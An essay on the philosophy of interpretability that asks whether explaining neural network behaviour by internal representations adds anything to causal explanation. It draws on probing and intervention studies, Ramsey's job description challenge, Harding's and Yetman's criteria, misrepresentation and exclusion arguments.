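# Do representational explanations of neural network behaviour add to causal explanations?

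## Internal states, causes and contents in a trained network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Interpretability is the study of how these programs reach their outputs. Researchers in the field often explain their findings by saying that something inside the network represents something outside it, such as a curve, a face or the position on a game board.

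Psychologists and philosophers have long explained human and animal behaviour by appeal to representations, but with only partial access to the living brain. Access to neural networks is nearly complete. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out that only the computing power their tools require limits what researchers can observe or change in such a system. In a blog post on explanation methods, the Stanford AI Lab called it "something of a paradox" that a network is a closed, deterministic system whose operations anyone can trace one at a time, yet explaining why it makes its predictions remains one of the hard problems of AI. If researchers can already observe the causes, this raises the question of what representational explanations add. The answer depends largely on what "cause", "representation" and "add" mean.

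### Weights, activations and training

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number called its weight, and each unit takes on a number called its activation when the network processes an input. To get a unit's activation, the program multiplies each activation in the layer below by the weight on the connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write the whole computation as a(l) = f_l(a(l−1)), where a(0) is the input, a(l) is the list of activations at layer l, and the last list is the output. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

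Geiger and colleagues write out a very small network. Its four inputs stand for two pairs of objects, and its task is to determine whether the pairs are alike, in that either both match or neither does. Two units in the first layer after the input receive the first pair, x1 and x2. One has the weights 1 and −1, so its activation is ReLU(x1 − x2). The other has the weights reversed, so its activation is ReLU(x2 − x1). Both activations are zero when the inputs are equal, and one is positive when they differ. Another two units do the same for the second pair, and later layers combine the results. A reader can check every step by hand, but Geiger and colleagues still say that such a pair of units represents the sameness of its two inputs, provided that the inputs and the output already have meanings.

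To train a network, engineers start from random weights, run the network on examples and measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent then calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error and makes those changes. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Training produces structure that no engineer put there. For example, a classifier that starts from raw pixels may develop early layers that detect edges and later ones that respond to parts of objects (Landau and Keren 2026, *The Concept of Representation in ML*).

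Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, examined such structure unit by unit in the image classifier InceptionV1. They found families of units that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each unit to its own orientation. Activity in an earlier unit raises a later unit's activation if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. When they traced the weights from a simple curve detector to a more sophisticated one, the strong positive weights lay along the shape of the curve. They then built replacement curve detectors, setting every weight by hand from their account of the algorithm, and these behaved much like the originals.

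### Causal explanation

Most interpretability researchers rely, knowingly or not, on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, usually called interventionism. On this account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention here is a manipulation that affects E, if at all, only through C. The standard example is a randomised experiment.

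Explaining why E has the value it has requires a general relation between C and E that holds under at least some interventions, along with the actual value of C. Together these must answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions" about how E would have turned out if C had been different. This requirement excludes true but irrelevant facts from explanations. In an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. He still would not have become pregnant if he had stopped taking them, so the pills do not explain why he didn't.

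A general causal relation need not hold everywhere. Hooke's law gives a spring's force correctly until the spring stretches too far. Similarly, a finding about which activation changes a classifier's label may hold for the photographs a researcher tried but not for others.

The hand-written network shows why identifying the difference-makers takes more than access to the numbers. Suppose the first pair of inputs is 1 and 1, so that both of its units are at zero. Changing one input to 0 raises one of the units to 1, but changing both inputs to 0 leaves both units at zero. Everything downstream therefore depends on whether the inputs match, not on which value they share. A complete record of the arithmetic implies this, but it also contains many numbers that, like the pills, make no difference to the outcome, and someone has to sort them from the numbers that do. The causes in a network are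 thus "open to view" only in the sense that every step can be inspected.

An internal state through which an input affects an output is a causal mediator. One can describe a mediator entirely by what changes it and what it changes, without saying what it represents.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the thing inside the system that does the representing, from its content, which is what the vehicle represents. The content can be true or false of the case at hand.

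In a neural network, the vehicle of a representation is often spread over many units. A layer's activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point in activation space, which has one dimension per unit. A direction in that space corresponds to a fixed weighting of the units. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness" direction, along which a large activation means that the model is representing the input as strongly involving furriness.

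A bird photograph makes the distinction concrete. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, worked with CLIP, an image model that learned from language as well as pictures. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of its layer 11. This is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few directions from a large stock, in this case 24,576. In a photograph that the classifier labelled "blue jay" they selected the bird's wing and looked up the direction most active there. The other images that activated it strongly showed blue feathers. They then turned that direction down in the activations and let the rest of the computation run, and the label changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. (They offer this as an illustration; it is not a success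 rate over many photographs.)

The vehicle here is the direction in layer 11. It is in the computer and has a size, and turning it down has effects. The content is the claim that the bird has blue feathers in this part of the picture. If the same direction were strongly active over a patch of blue cloth, the vehicle would have the same effects as before, but its content would be false, which would make this a case of misrepresentation. Someone could reply that the content was only ever "blue texture", in which case there is no mistake. How to settle such disputes, and what a state needs in order to have content at all, are separate questions.

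Vehicles and contents also do not always correspond one to one. Olah and colleagues describe one unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Conversely, Barez and colleagues warn that even if one direction steers a language model towards refusing requests, refusal may have other vehicles in the model. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, therefore separate research on which contents models learn to represent from research on which parts or patterns of the network carry them.

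Interpretability papers often blur the distinction between a network's internal states and what they represent, mostly through the word "feature". Iwan Williams collected examples in a post titled *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*. *Zoom In* says that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of things inside the network. But it also denies that a unit responds to "some subtle shared feature" of cats and cars, and that feature would belong to the cats and the cars. A 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues uses "features" mainly for properties of images, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but also for curve detectors, which are parts of the network.

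Later papers differ on whether a feature is something in the model or something the model represents. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, and calls the direction that encodes it a "feature vector". Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a subspace of a (possibly re-described) activation space, and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question. Barez and colleagues also define it as a geometric structure in activation space. But when they explain how a network can hold more features than it has dimensions, they write that features "cannot be represented as orthogonal directions", which makes the feature the thing represented. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) also uses the word in both senses. The feature in its title is something in the model that activates, but in its background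 section networks represent "input features" as directions.

This is usually harmless because the context makes the sense clear, but it matters when we ask what representation adds to causes. "The blue-feather feature changed the label" might mean that a direction in layer 11 changed it, that the bird's plumage did, or that the direction changed it because of what the direction represents. Showing the first does not establish the last. The word "representation" needs the same care because, as Williams and colleagues note, machine-learning researchers sometimes use it for any pattern of activations between input and output.

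### Probes and interventions

Researchers have two basic ways of connecting a network's activations with anything else, and one is to train a probe, a small model that reads a property off the activations. To look for refusal, for instance, they label a set of prompts by whether a language model refused them and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations of one layer. If the classifier does well, refusal is decodable from that layer. Joshi and colleagues argue that this is not enough to claim that the model represents refusal there, because something earlier in the network might affect both the layer and the refusal without the layer helping to cause it.

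In an intervention, a researcher changes one part of a system from outside to see what else changes. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) set one sparse-autoencoder feature of an aircraft classifier to zero, ran the remaining layers, and compared the effect on the output with the effect of zeroing a randomly chosen feature. A result of this kind shows that the change affected the output for the images tested.

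Observing when an internal state is active and intervening on it can give different impressions of what it represents. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compares the two methods for features of image models. The images in which a feature is active show the visual contexts where it occurs, but those images may share several properties. Increasing the feature's activation and reconstructing the image can isolate one property. In one case, the change was a whiter tail.

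### Three senses of "add"

The claim that representation adds something to a causal explanation may mean that it supplies new causal information. Rescorla (2018) defends a view of this sort for psychology in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*. On this view, psychologists explain behaviour causally by specifying how it would have differed if an intervention had changed various factors, including psychological states. For networks, the question is whether citing a state's content helps answer any what-if questions that can't be answered by describing the state only as a mediator.

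A different claim is that representation explains facts beyond the output itself, such as its success or error. A classifier's weights and activations determine that it gives the label "Clark's nutcracker", but whether that label is wrong also depends on the bird. Success and error are relations between an output and the world. Content is also a relation to the world, so it might explain success and error even if it does not help explain the output itself. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that almost always judges correctly whether two inputs are the same. One pair of different inputs, however, produces the internal state that normally goes with equal inputs, and this leads to a wrong label. They find it natural to say that the network misrepresents the inputs as the same, and suggest that this "perhaps" helps to explain the wrong label.

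The third possibility is that representational explanations help the investigator understand the network. According to the Stanford AI Lab, tracing a model's arithmetic fails to give human-intelligible answers to the questions people have about it, such as whether it treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. On a much smaller scale, Olah and colleagues report that individual weights became meaningful to them once they understood what the units at either end responded to. Such a gain is real, but it depends on the investigator, and one with different tools might not need it.

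The answer can be yes in one of these senses and no in another. One could hold that turning down a direction in layer 11 fully accounts for the change of label, whatever the direction is about, and still think that its content explains why the classifier usually gets blue jays right. One could also think that "blue feathers" is a useful name for keeping track of one direction among 24,576 but explains nothing. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that a network uses but that have no natural description in human terms. If there are such concepts, their contents might explain the network's success without helping anyone understand it better.

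## What makes an internal state a representation

A representational explanation can add to a causal one only if affecting a network's output is not enough to make an internal state a representation. Every state that affects the output is among its causes, so if that were enough, a representational explanation would just be a causal one in different words.

### The job description challenge

In *Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, the philosopher of cognitive science William Ramsey (2007) asks anyone who posits representations inside a mind to explain, in causal or computational terms, what a state does when it functions as a representation. He calls this the "job description challenge". When biologists posit genes, they likewise specify what genes do, and can then look for the chemical structures that do it.

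An internal state may be essential to a network's performance without contributing to it as a representation. Suppose a theory of some bodily process includes a pump, but the structure it calls a pump only absorbs a chemical compound. The structure may exist and the process may depend on it, but it is a sponge. Ramsey's example of a bad answer to the question of how a state serves as a representation is that it is "a mere causal relay", triggered by something earlier and triggering something later. Many things do that without representing anything.

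Explaining where a state gets its content does not meet the challenge either. A compass needle is about north because its position depends on magnetic north. But someone could fully understand this dependence without knowing that people navigate by compass, and Ramsey thinks the compass serves as a representation because of that use. No one inside a brain or a network reads its states the way a person reads a compass, and positing an inner reader would only raise the same question about that reader's own representations. A good answer therefore has to describe a use that needs no inner reader and that not every internal state has.

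Ramsey complained that many theories of the mind don't try to say what makes an internal state a representation. The word "representation", he wrote, had come to mean "little more than 'inner' or 'causally relevant' state". He argued that this made a purely mechanical account of the mind almost inconceivable, because any internal state that responded to particular inputs would count as representing them. In 2017 he repeated the complaint, writing that the representational theory of mind was turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind" (quoted in Yetman, 2025, *Representation in large language models*).

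Ramsey thought that older theories, on which the mind manipulates symbols as a conventional computer program does, could meet the challenge, largely because some of their internal states work like maps. He thought that most newer theories, including those based on neural networks, could not. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, denies that map-like states meet it. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, rejects Ramsey's verdict on the newer theories. He argues that a network without states that reflect the structure of the world would have to memorise its task case by case, and that there are far too many cases to do so. This is a good reason to expect orderly relations between a successful network's states and the world. But it mainly concerns whether the states depend on the world, as a compass needle depends on north, and Ramsey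 also wants to know how the system uses that dependence.

### The word in engineering and in philosophy

According to Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the permissive use of "representation" that Ramsey complained about is standard in machine learning, where the word often just means "intermediate activation". Landau and Keren defend this use as productive for engineering because it lets people compare and improve how models encode their inputs. Philosophers usually require a state to play the right role in the system as well as track something.

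*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts uses of the word "representation" into three levels. At the first, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At the second, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or be in a format that later stages could use. Information can meet either condition without the other. The signals leaving the eye carry useful information about which object is in view, but a simple linear decoder can't extract it. A rat's brain might encode the texture of a maze's walls in an easily readable way even though texture doesn't help the rat find food. At the third level, the system must actually use the information.

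Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, since each suits a different kind of research. An engineer who wants to know whether a layer has discarded irrelevant detail needs only the first level. An explanation that appeals to what a state represents needs more, and problems arise when researchers use evidence from one level to support a conclusion at another. Landau and Keren's example is the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, who found that as models get larger, they become more alike in which inputs they treat as similar, and proposed that the models were converging on the structure of a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply that agreement between two sets of activations doesn't establish what either set represents. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that much of the agreement disappeared once they corrected for the greater number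 of chance correlations in larger models.

According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that representation in AI engineering differs from representation in cognitive science in its semantic content, its use and its ability to misrepresent. If Poth and Schuster are right, finding representations in the engineers' sense in a network does not show that the network has the kind that explains thought.

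### Harding's criteria and Yetman's conditions

Harding proposes criteria for representation, along with experiments that could test them. She starts from explanations that researchers already find natural. Suppose BERT, an early language model, classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it did so because it represented "waltzes" as a verb. To check this explanation, the researcher needs to know what it means for a network to represent a word as a verb.

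Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property of the inputs to a task if:

- the pattern carries information about the property (Information);
- the system uses that information to perform the task (Use);
- the activations for a particular input could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property (Misrepresentation).

She offers these as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition. Yetman gives four conditions, which he considers jointly sufficient without claiming that each is necessary. A state R of a system represents a feature z if:

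- R carries information about z (Information);
- the system can exploit that information (Exploitability);
- exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z (Behaviour);
- R plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour (Role).

Yetman explains exploitability with a map of Toronto. Someone who can navigate by the map can exploit its information about the streets, but someone who can only use it to mop up milk cannot. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because its owner doesn't use it for anything to do with ink.

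Both authors measure information as mutual information. The entropy H(X) of a variable is the uncertainty about its value, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. The mutual information between X and Y is the difference:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

(An early draft of Yetman's paper misprints the last term as H(H|Y).)

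The small hand-written network that compares pairs of inputs is an example. Let x1 and x2 each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently, and let X be whether they differ. They differ half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit. Let Y be the activation of the unit that computes ReLU(x1 − x2). This unit is active only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, which happens a quarter of the time, and the inputs then certainly differ. The rest of the time it outputs 0, and the inputs differ in one case out of three, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.918 bits. So H(X|Y) = ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 0.918 = 0.689 bits, and the unit carries 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits about whether the inputs differ. The unit and its partner, which computes ReLU(x2 − x1), together carry the full bit.

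But the two inputs together also carry the full bit before the network has computed anything. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows more generally that, under a mild assumption, the activations of a model such as BERT contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. Carrying information is therefore an easy condition to meet, and we have to rely mostly on the other conditions to pick out representations.

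Harding tests for information with a probe. If a probe can predict the property from activations it was not trained on, its accuracy sets a lower limit on the mutual information between the activations and the property. To test whether the model uses this information, a researcher alters the activations so that probes' predictions of the property become less certain, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two closer to 50% each. A switch to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would be no evidence that the model uses this information, because the verb is still singular.

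The researcher must also leave the activations' information about other properties roughly intact. This is difficult because the same activations carry information about many properties. An intervention meant to remove the subject's number might also damage information about the sentence's structure, and the output would get worse because of that damage.

The two accounts line up as follows.

| What the state must do | Harding | Yetman | Kind of fact |
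|---|---|---|---|
| Vary with the property | Information | Information | Statistical |
| Carry the information in a form the system can draw on | No separate criterion, but the test for use relies on probes that could plausibly read the activations as later layers do | Exploitability | Causal: what would happen under possible changes |
| Affect what the system does | Use | Role | Causal |
| Support a certain kind of behaviour | Performance of a given task | Behaviour | Causal, once someone has said which behaviour matters |
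| Be capable of being false | Misrepresentation | No condition | Neither: it needs a standard of correctness |

On Harding's account, whether a state is a representation depends on the task. Yetman objects that a map of Toronto should help explain every trip its owner makes in the city, not just one from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. This objection matters less for a single experiment, which always involves a particular task, than for a general claim that a network represents something.

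The last row shows the more important difference. A state that meets all of Yetman's conditions is a causal mediator, correlates with some feature, and has effects suited to behaviour involving that feature. This description is demanding, but someone could give it in full without ever thinking of the state as true or false.

### Misrepresentation

Harding includes misrepresentation because people often want to explain why networks fail. To test whether BERT misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb, a researcher would change the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, disturb as little else as possible, and check whether BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical.

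This intervention, "correct", is a special case of a more general one, which Harding calls "modify", that moves the probes' reading towards any label the researcher chooses. The output's response to "modify" is an ordinary causal fact. In "correct", the chosen label is the true one, and the result counts only if the output improves. The physical manipulation is of the same kind, but the description now includes a true label and a measure of output quality. Neither is in the activations, and Harding stipulates a task that supplies both.

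The test for use also mentions worse outputs, but it can be stated without calling them worse. One could say only that the probabilities of "is" and "are" moved closer together. A description of misrepresentation, however, must include the true label.

The amount of information a state carries about a property doesn't determine whether the state represents that property correctly. Suppose a property is present in half of all cases. A state that matches it nine times out of ten, both when the property is present and when it is absent, carries 0.53 bits of information about it, and so does a state that mismatches it nine times out of ten. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person who puts on glasses that flip the visual image and reaches left for things that are on the right. We would naturally say that this person's visual system misrepresents where things are, yet it carries as much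 information about their locations as before.

Yetman deliberately leaves out misrepresentation. Harding, like the philosopher Nicholas Shea, wants correct representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, but Yetman thinks neither does so on its own. Someone with a good map of Toronto will still get lost if they always hold it the wrong way round, and someone whose map shows only the highways correctly will do fine as long as they stay on the highways.

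The second case is a real problem for Harding's test. Correcting the side streets on the map would not improve the driver's performance, so the test would not detect that they were wrong. (Harding allows that misrepresentation doesn't always make performance worse.) But to describe the case, Yetman has to say that the map depicts the side streets incorrectly, and none of his four conditions explains what makes it incorrect. His examples show that being wrong is different from failing, which is compatible with Harding's requirement that a representation be capable of being wrong. Ramsey thinks that this capacity is part of the ordinary concept of representation, and that a technical notion without it wouldn't be a notion of representation. Miłkowski argues in *Representationalism and Rationality* that the capacity matters because learning from mistakes requires misrepresentation.

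### The disjunction problem

A theory that allows for misrepresentation needs a way to identify which uses of a state are mistakes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed that correlation is a poor way to do this. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue for interpretability researchers, applies his argument to a network that removes noise from images. The network has a direction that is active when a picture contains a horse. When the network is given a noisy picture of a cow at night, the direction also becomes active, and the network fills in a horse.

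Suppose a direction in a network activates for horses and also for a cow at night. The obvious interpretation is that the network has mistaken the cow for a horse, but one could also say that the direction represents "horse or cow at night", in which case the network was right. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the second interpretation makes the content a disjunction (an "or" statement). The same problem arises if someone replies that a direction for blue feathers only ever represented blue texture.

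Mutual information favours the wrong answer. Imagine 100 equally likely pictures: 50 with a horse, 5 with a cow at night and 45 with neither. If the direction is active for exactly the first 55, it carries 0.76 bits about whether there is a horse and 0.99 bits about whether there is a horse or a cow at night. If a state represented whatever it carried the most information about, its errors would become part of its content and it could never be wrong. The philosopher Fred Dretske's notion of information excludes error more directly because, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so.

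More interventions of the usual kind won't settle which content the direction has, because turning it up makes the network draw a horse, and turning it down prevents this, whichever content we assign. This ambiguity can also mislead an interpretability researcher who finds that a direction responds to horses and to some cows. The researcher may conclude that it has two meanings, when it means only "horse" and the network sometimes misclassifies cows.

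A commenter on the dialogue suggests looking at predictions. If the observer expects to see a horse when someone shines a torch on the animal, and a cow appears, then the observer was objectively wrong. This works well for the image network, because its finished picture can be compared with the original. But it relies on a standard for outputs, and doesn't explain how a mistake in the output makes a particular internal state false. Philosophers who follow Ruth Millikan look for the standard in the state's function. If selection or training shaped the direction to respond to horses, then responding to a cow is a malfunction. In either case, the standard comes from outside the pattern of activations and its present effects.

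### Three hard cases

Some internal states are decodable but unused. Suppose a probe can decode the subject's number from a layer with near-perfect accuracy, but removing that information does not change the network's output. The state is then a representation at the first two of Baker and colleagues' levels but not at the third. It fails Harding's criterion of use and Yetman's condition of role, even if the system could in principle exploit it. This is the right result for explaining behaviour, because a state that makes no difference to an output can't help to explain it. However, it is harder to be sure that the state is unused. Later layers may use the information in a form that the researcher's probes missed and the intervention left intact. The network may also use the information only in another task, in which case Harding's criteria give different results for the two tasks.

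A unit that only relays a signal is a harder case, because it can meet all of Harding's criteria and all of Yetman's conditions. Suppose we add a unit that copies the activation of the direction for horses and sends it to the next layer. The copy carries the same information as the original, and if the next layer has no other access to that information, removing the copy changes the output. The copy is wrong when the original is wrong, and correcting the copy improves the result.

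One could accept this, since a photocopy of a map is also a map, however easy it was to make. But then the copy is a representation because of what later layers do with it, and neither account says much about what they must do beyond responding suitably. Ramsey would call that too little, and he and John Krakauer have since argued that descriptions of causal mediators do equally well for the brain. Zina Ward raises the same issue for states that issue commands. As Sprevak and Fallon summarise her view, such a state represents its outcome, rather than just triggering it, if the way it brings the outcome about does not depend on any one behaviour. A comparable condition on the horse direction might be that different parts of the network can use it for different purposes, which a relay with a single fixed effect would fail.

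A lookup table stores an output for every input it covers. Yetman's example is a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, so it can't give the answer to 13 × 12. Suppose a program finds the row that matches its input and holds the row's number in memory before it reads off the answer. The row number carries complete information about the input, including whether the product is even, and the program's answer depends on that number. If carrying information and affecting the output were enough to make something a representation, the row number would represent whether the product is even.

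The fuller accounts exclude the lookup table because it doesn't generalise. If the rows are numbered at random, a probe trained on half of them will do no better than chance on the other half, so the row number fails Harding's practical test for information even though the mutual information is as high as it can be. Yetman's account requires robust behaviour, and behaviour that breaks down at the first unfamiliar input isn't robust.

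For the same reason, the line between tables and representations is not sharp. Yetman considers a translation program that groups English words by the pairs of letters they contain. It has never seen "kitty", but it groups the word with "kitten" and returns *chaton*. Some critics describe language models as approximate tables of this kind. Yetman replies that such a program does use representations, because its groups of words are stored representations of features of the input. Pure tables are also impractical for most of what networks do. Poldrack calculates that there are 256^1,542,984 possible greyscale images the size of one photograph of his cat, which has about 1.5 million pixels with 256 possible shades each. A table covering all of these images would need an entry for each one.

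## The argument that content adds nothing to the causes

If what makes an internal state true or false lies outside the activations, it is hard to see how the state's content could help to produce the network's output. Philosophers have developed this difficulty into an argument about minds, which can be restated for neural networks:

1. The input, the weights and the activations together fix the output.
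2. A state's content depends partly on things outside the computation, such as the network's training history or the world its inputs come from.
3. So two networks with identical weights could differ in the content of their states, but they would never give different outputs for the same input.
4. Only what makes a difference to the output explains it.

It follows that content does not explain the output.

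The first premise comes close to simply describing how the machine works. Language models often pick the next word partly at random, but we can count the random numbers as part of the input. The second premise is more controversial, though many theories of content support it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes one such theory, on which an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the disposition to produce it. For a language model, the relevant history is its training. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) presents a broader view, externalism, on which a person's internal features don't fully determine what they can represent. On this view, someone could know everything about the computations inside a speaker and still not know what the speaker's words mean, because their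 meaning also depends on how other people use them.

### Exclusion and wide content

The argument draws on two worries about how the mind can affect the body. The better known is the exclusion argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* credits mainly to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Suppose Jennie eats a peach because she wants one. Some state of her brain is sufficient to cause her movements. If her desire is distinct from that brain state, it seems to contribute nothing to causing them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003), such arguments typically assume that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, and that these effects don't routinely have a second, separate cause.

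In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo illustrates the reasoning with a boy in a Ray Bradbury novel who shouts orders from a rooftop and thinks the courthouse clock booms because he commands it. The clock's machinery already guarantees that it will boom. The general principle is that if factors distinct from X guarantee an outcome, X is causally irrelevant to it.

If this principle ruled out content as a cause of a neural network's behaviour, it would also rule out weights and activations. A chip stores each activation as a pattern of electrical charge, and other chips could store the same number differently. The charges are sufficient for whatever the computer does next, so by the same reasoning the weights and activations would add nothing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the argument threatens every property that different physical systems can have in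 different ways, including those that biologists and geologists study. Anyone who accepts that activations cause outputs therefore needs some other reason to deny that contents do.

The argument resembles an older worry about "wide" content, meaning content that depends on a thinker's surroundings or history. Fred Dretske compared such content to the value of a coin. A quarter is a quarter because a United States mint made it, but a vending machine responds only to the coin's physical make-up, so it would respond in the same way to a perfect counterfeit. Similarly, the blue-feathers direction in an image model would have the same effect on the label wherever its content came from.

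In a blog post, *Anxiety about the internal*, Anne Jaap Jacobson applies this reasoning to theories that base content on learning or evolution. The evolutionary history of frogs adds no causal power to the neural path from a frog's seeing a speck to its shooting out its tongue. Jacobson allows that facts of this sort may explain other things. For example, a birthday cake's ingredients explain why the recipient came out in a rash, but whether it is a perfect gift depends on its social setting.

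### Two identical weight files

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person, a thought experiment that Landau and Keren apply to AI. This "Swampman" would behave just as the person would have, but would have no past. If content depends on evolution or learning, Swampman's brain states would at first have no content.

Weight files make the thought experiment easy to restate. Suppose one file holds the weights of a classifier that engineers trained on photographs of birds, and a random-number generator happens to write an identical file. If the file contains a million weights of 16 bits each, the odds against this are 2^16,000,000 to one, but nothing rules it out. Given the same photograph, the two networks have the same activations in every layer. If turning down one direction changes the label in the trained network,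 it does so in the other one too. No probe or intervention could tell them apart. But on a historical theory, the direction represents blue feathers in the trained network and nothing in its chance-made duplicate. (An ordinary copy of the trained file is a different matter. Its weights are what they are because of the training, so it has a claim to the same contents.)

Both networks could also have a training history. Two laboratories could start from the same random weights and use the same labels in the same order, with images that happen to match pixel for pixel, although one laboratory's images show live birds and the other's show painted models. Gradient descent would make the same calculations and end with the same weights. For an externalist, one network's states might still be about feathers and the other's about paint. This case resembles Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, where people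 who are just like us on the inside think about a different liquid when we think about water.

Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled contents at first, but thinks it could acquire them by interacting with its environment and learning from feedback. Suppose the original network's training had reached a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the average error. If engineers now train the chance-made duplicate on the same photographs, gradient descent will leave every weight as it is. If feedback that keeps a successful pattern in place is enough to give a state content, the duplicate's states will come to represent blue feathers even though no weight has changed.

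One could object that the two networks' outputs differ because, although they are the same number, only the trained network's output is a claim about a bird. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar reply about human action. Lilian's reaching for a glass counts as trying to get water because her belief is about water, so the belief's content is relevant to the action under that description. Critics suspect that this link comes only from how we describe the cause and the effect. Either way, the reply doesn't show that content helps explain the number.

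### Content as causal role

Functional-role theories reject the second premise. They hold that a state's content comes from its causes and effects within a system. The chance-made duplicate has the same internal organisation as the trained network, so its states would have the same contents.

Geiger and colleagues apply an idea of this kind to their small hand-written network, suggesting that its internal units get their content from their role in the comparison. But this only works once the inputs and outputs have meanings. In their illustration, the first pair of inputs stands for shapes and the second for facial expressions, so two of the units represent whether two faces have the same expression. If someone used the network to compare a pair of colours and a pair of sounds instead, the same two units would represent whether the sounds match, even though every weight and activation could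 be the same. The units' role inside the network therefore determines at most that they represent whether two inputs match.

A defender could extend the role to include the faces or sounds themselves, but then content again depends on things outside the computation. Or they could settle for "narrow" content, which is whatever internal duplicates have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to saying that a quarter and its perfect counterfeit share a "narrow value". The two coins do share whatever makes a vending machine accept them, but it isn't clear why we should call that value.

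Narrow content is among the causes of the output, but describing the state only as a causal mediator already covers everything that narrow content contributes. This reply makes content causal by identifying it with something already in the causal explanation.

### Proportionality

Other philosophers question whether the most detailed cause is always the best one. In an example of Yablo's, a pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets, and she pecks at a scarlet one. The target's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, but "She pecked because it was scarlet" is too narrow, because she would also have pecked at a crimson target. "She pecked because it was coloured" is too broad, because she wouldn't have pecked at a green one. The target's being red is proportional to the effect.

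Yablo makes this more precise by saying that one possible cause "screens off" another if the effect would still have occurred had the first been present without the second. Red screens off scarlet, because Sophie would have pecked at a target that was red but not scarlet. Yablo treats redness as part of scarletness, since being scarlet includes being red. On his principle, a cause must screen off anything it is part of, and none of its own parts may screen it off.

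This lets him answer the exclusion argument. If someone in pain winces, and would still have winced if a slightly different brain state had been the basis of the pain, then the pain is a better candidate for the cause of the wince than the exact brain state is.

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober argue that a causal claim need not be proportional to be true. Suppose Y depends on X, and both X = 3 and X = 22 give Y = 6. It would be strange to deny that X = 3 caused Y = 6 just because 22 would have had the same result. James Woodward agrees in *Proportionality* (2021) and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. A causal claim should not assert dependencies that don't exist, and the fewer real ones it omits, the better. On his version, "scarlet caused the pecking" isn't false, but it leaves out how Sophie would have responded to other shades of red.

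The small comparison network is a parallel case. Suppose the two inputs in the second pair match. If the first pair is 1 and 0, the first unit has an activation of 1 and the second has 0. If the first pair is 0 and 1, the activations are reversed. The next layer weights both units equally, so the output is the same either way. Explaining the output by the first unit's activation of 1 is like citing scarlet as the cause. The proportional cause is that one of the two units was active, since moving the activity to the other unit leaves the output unchanged, while silencing both changes it.

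Unlike a bare list of activations, the statement that the network "registered a mismatch" conveys this coarser cause. But "one of the two units was active" conveys it just as well without mentioning content, and is equally true of a duplicate of the network that arose by chance. Proportionality is a reason to cite higher-level causes, but we need a further argument to show that contents are among them.

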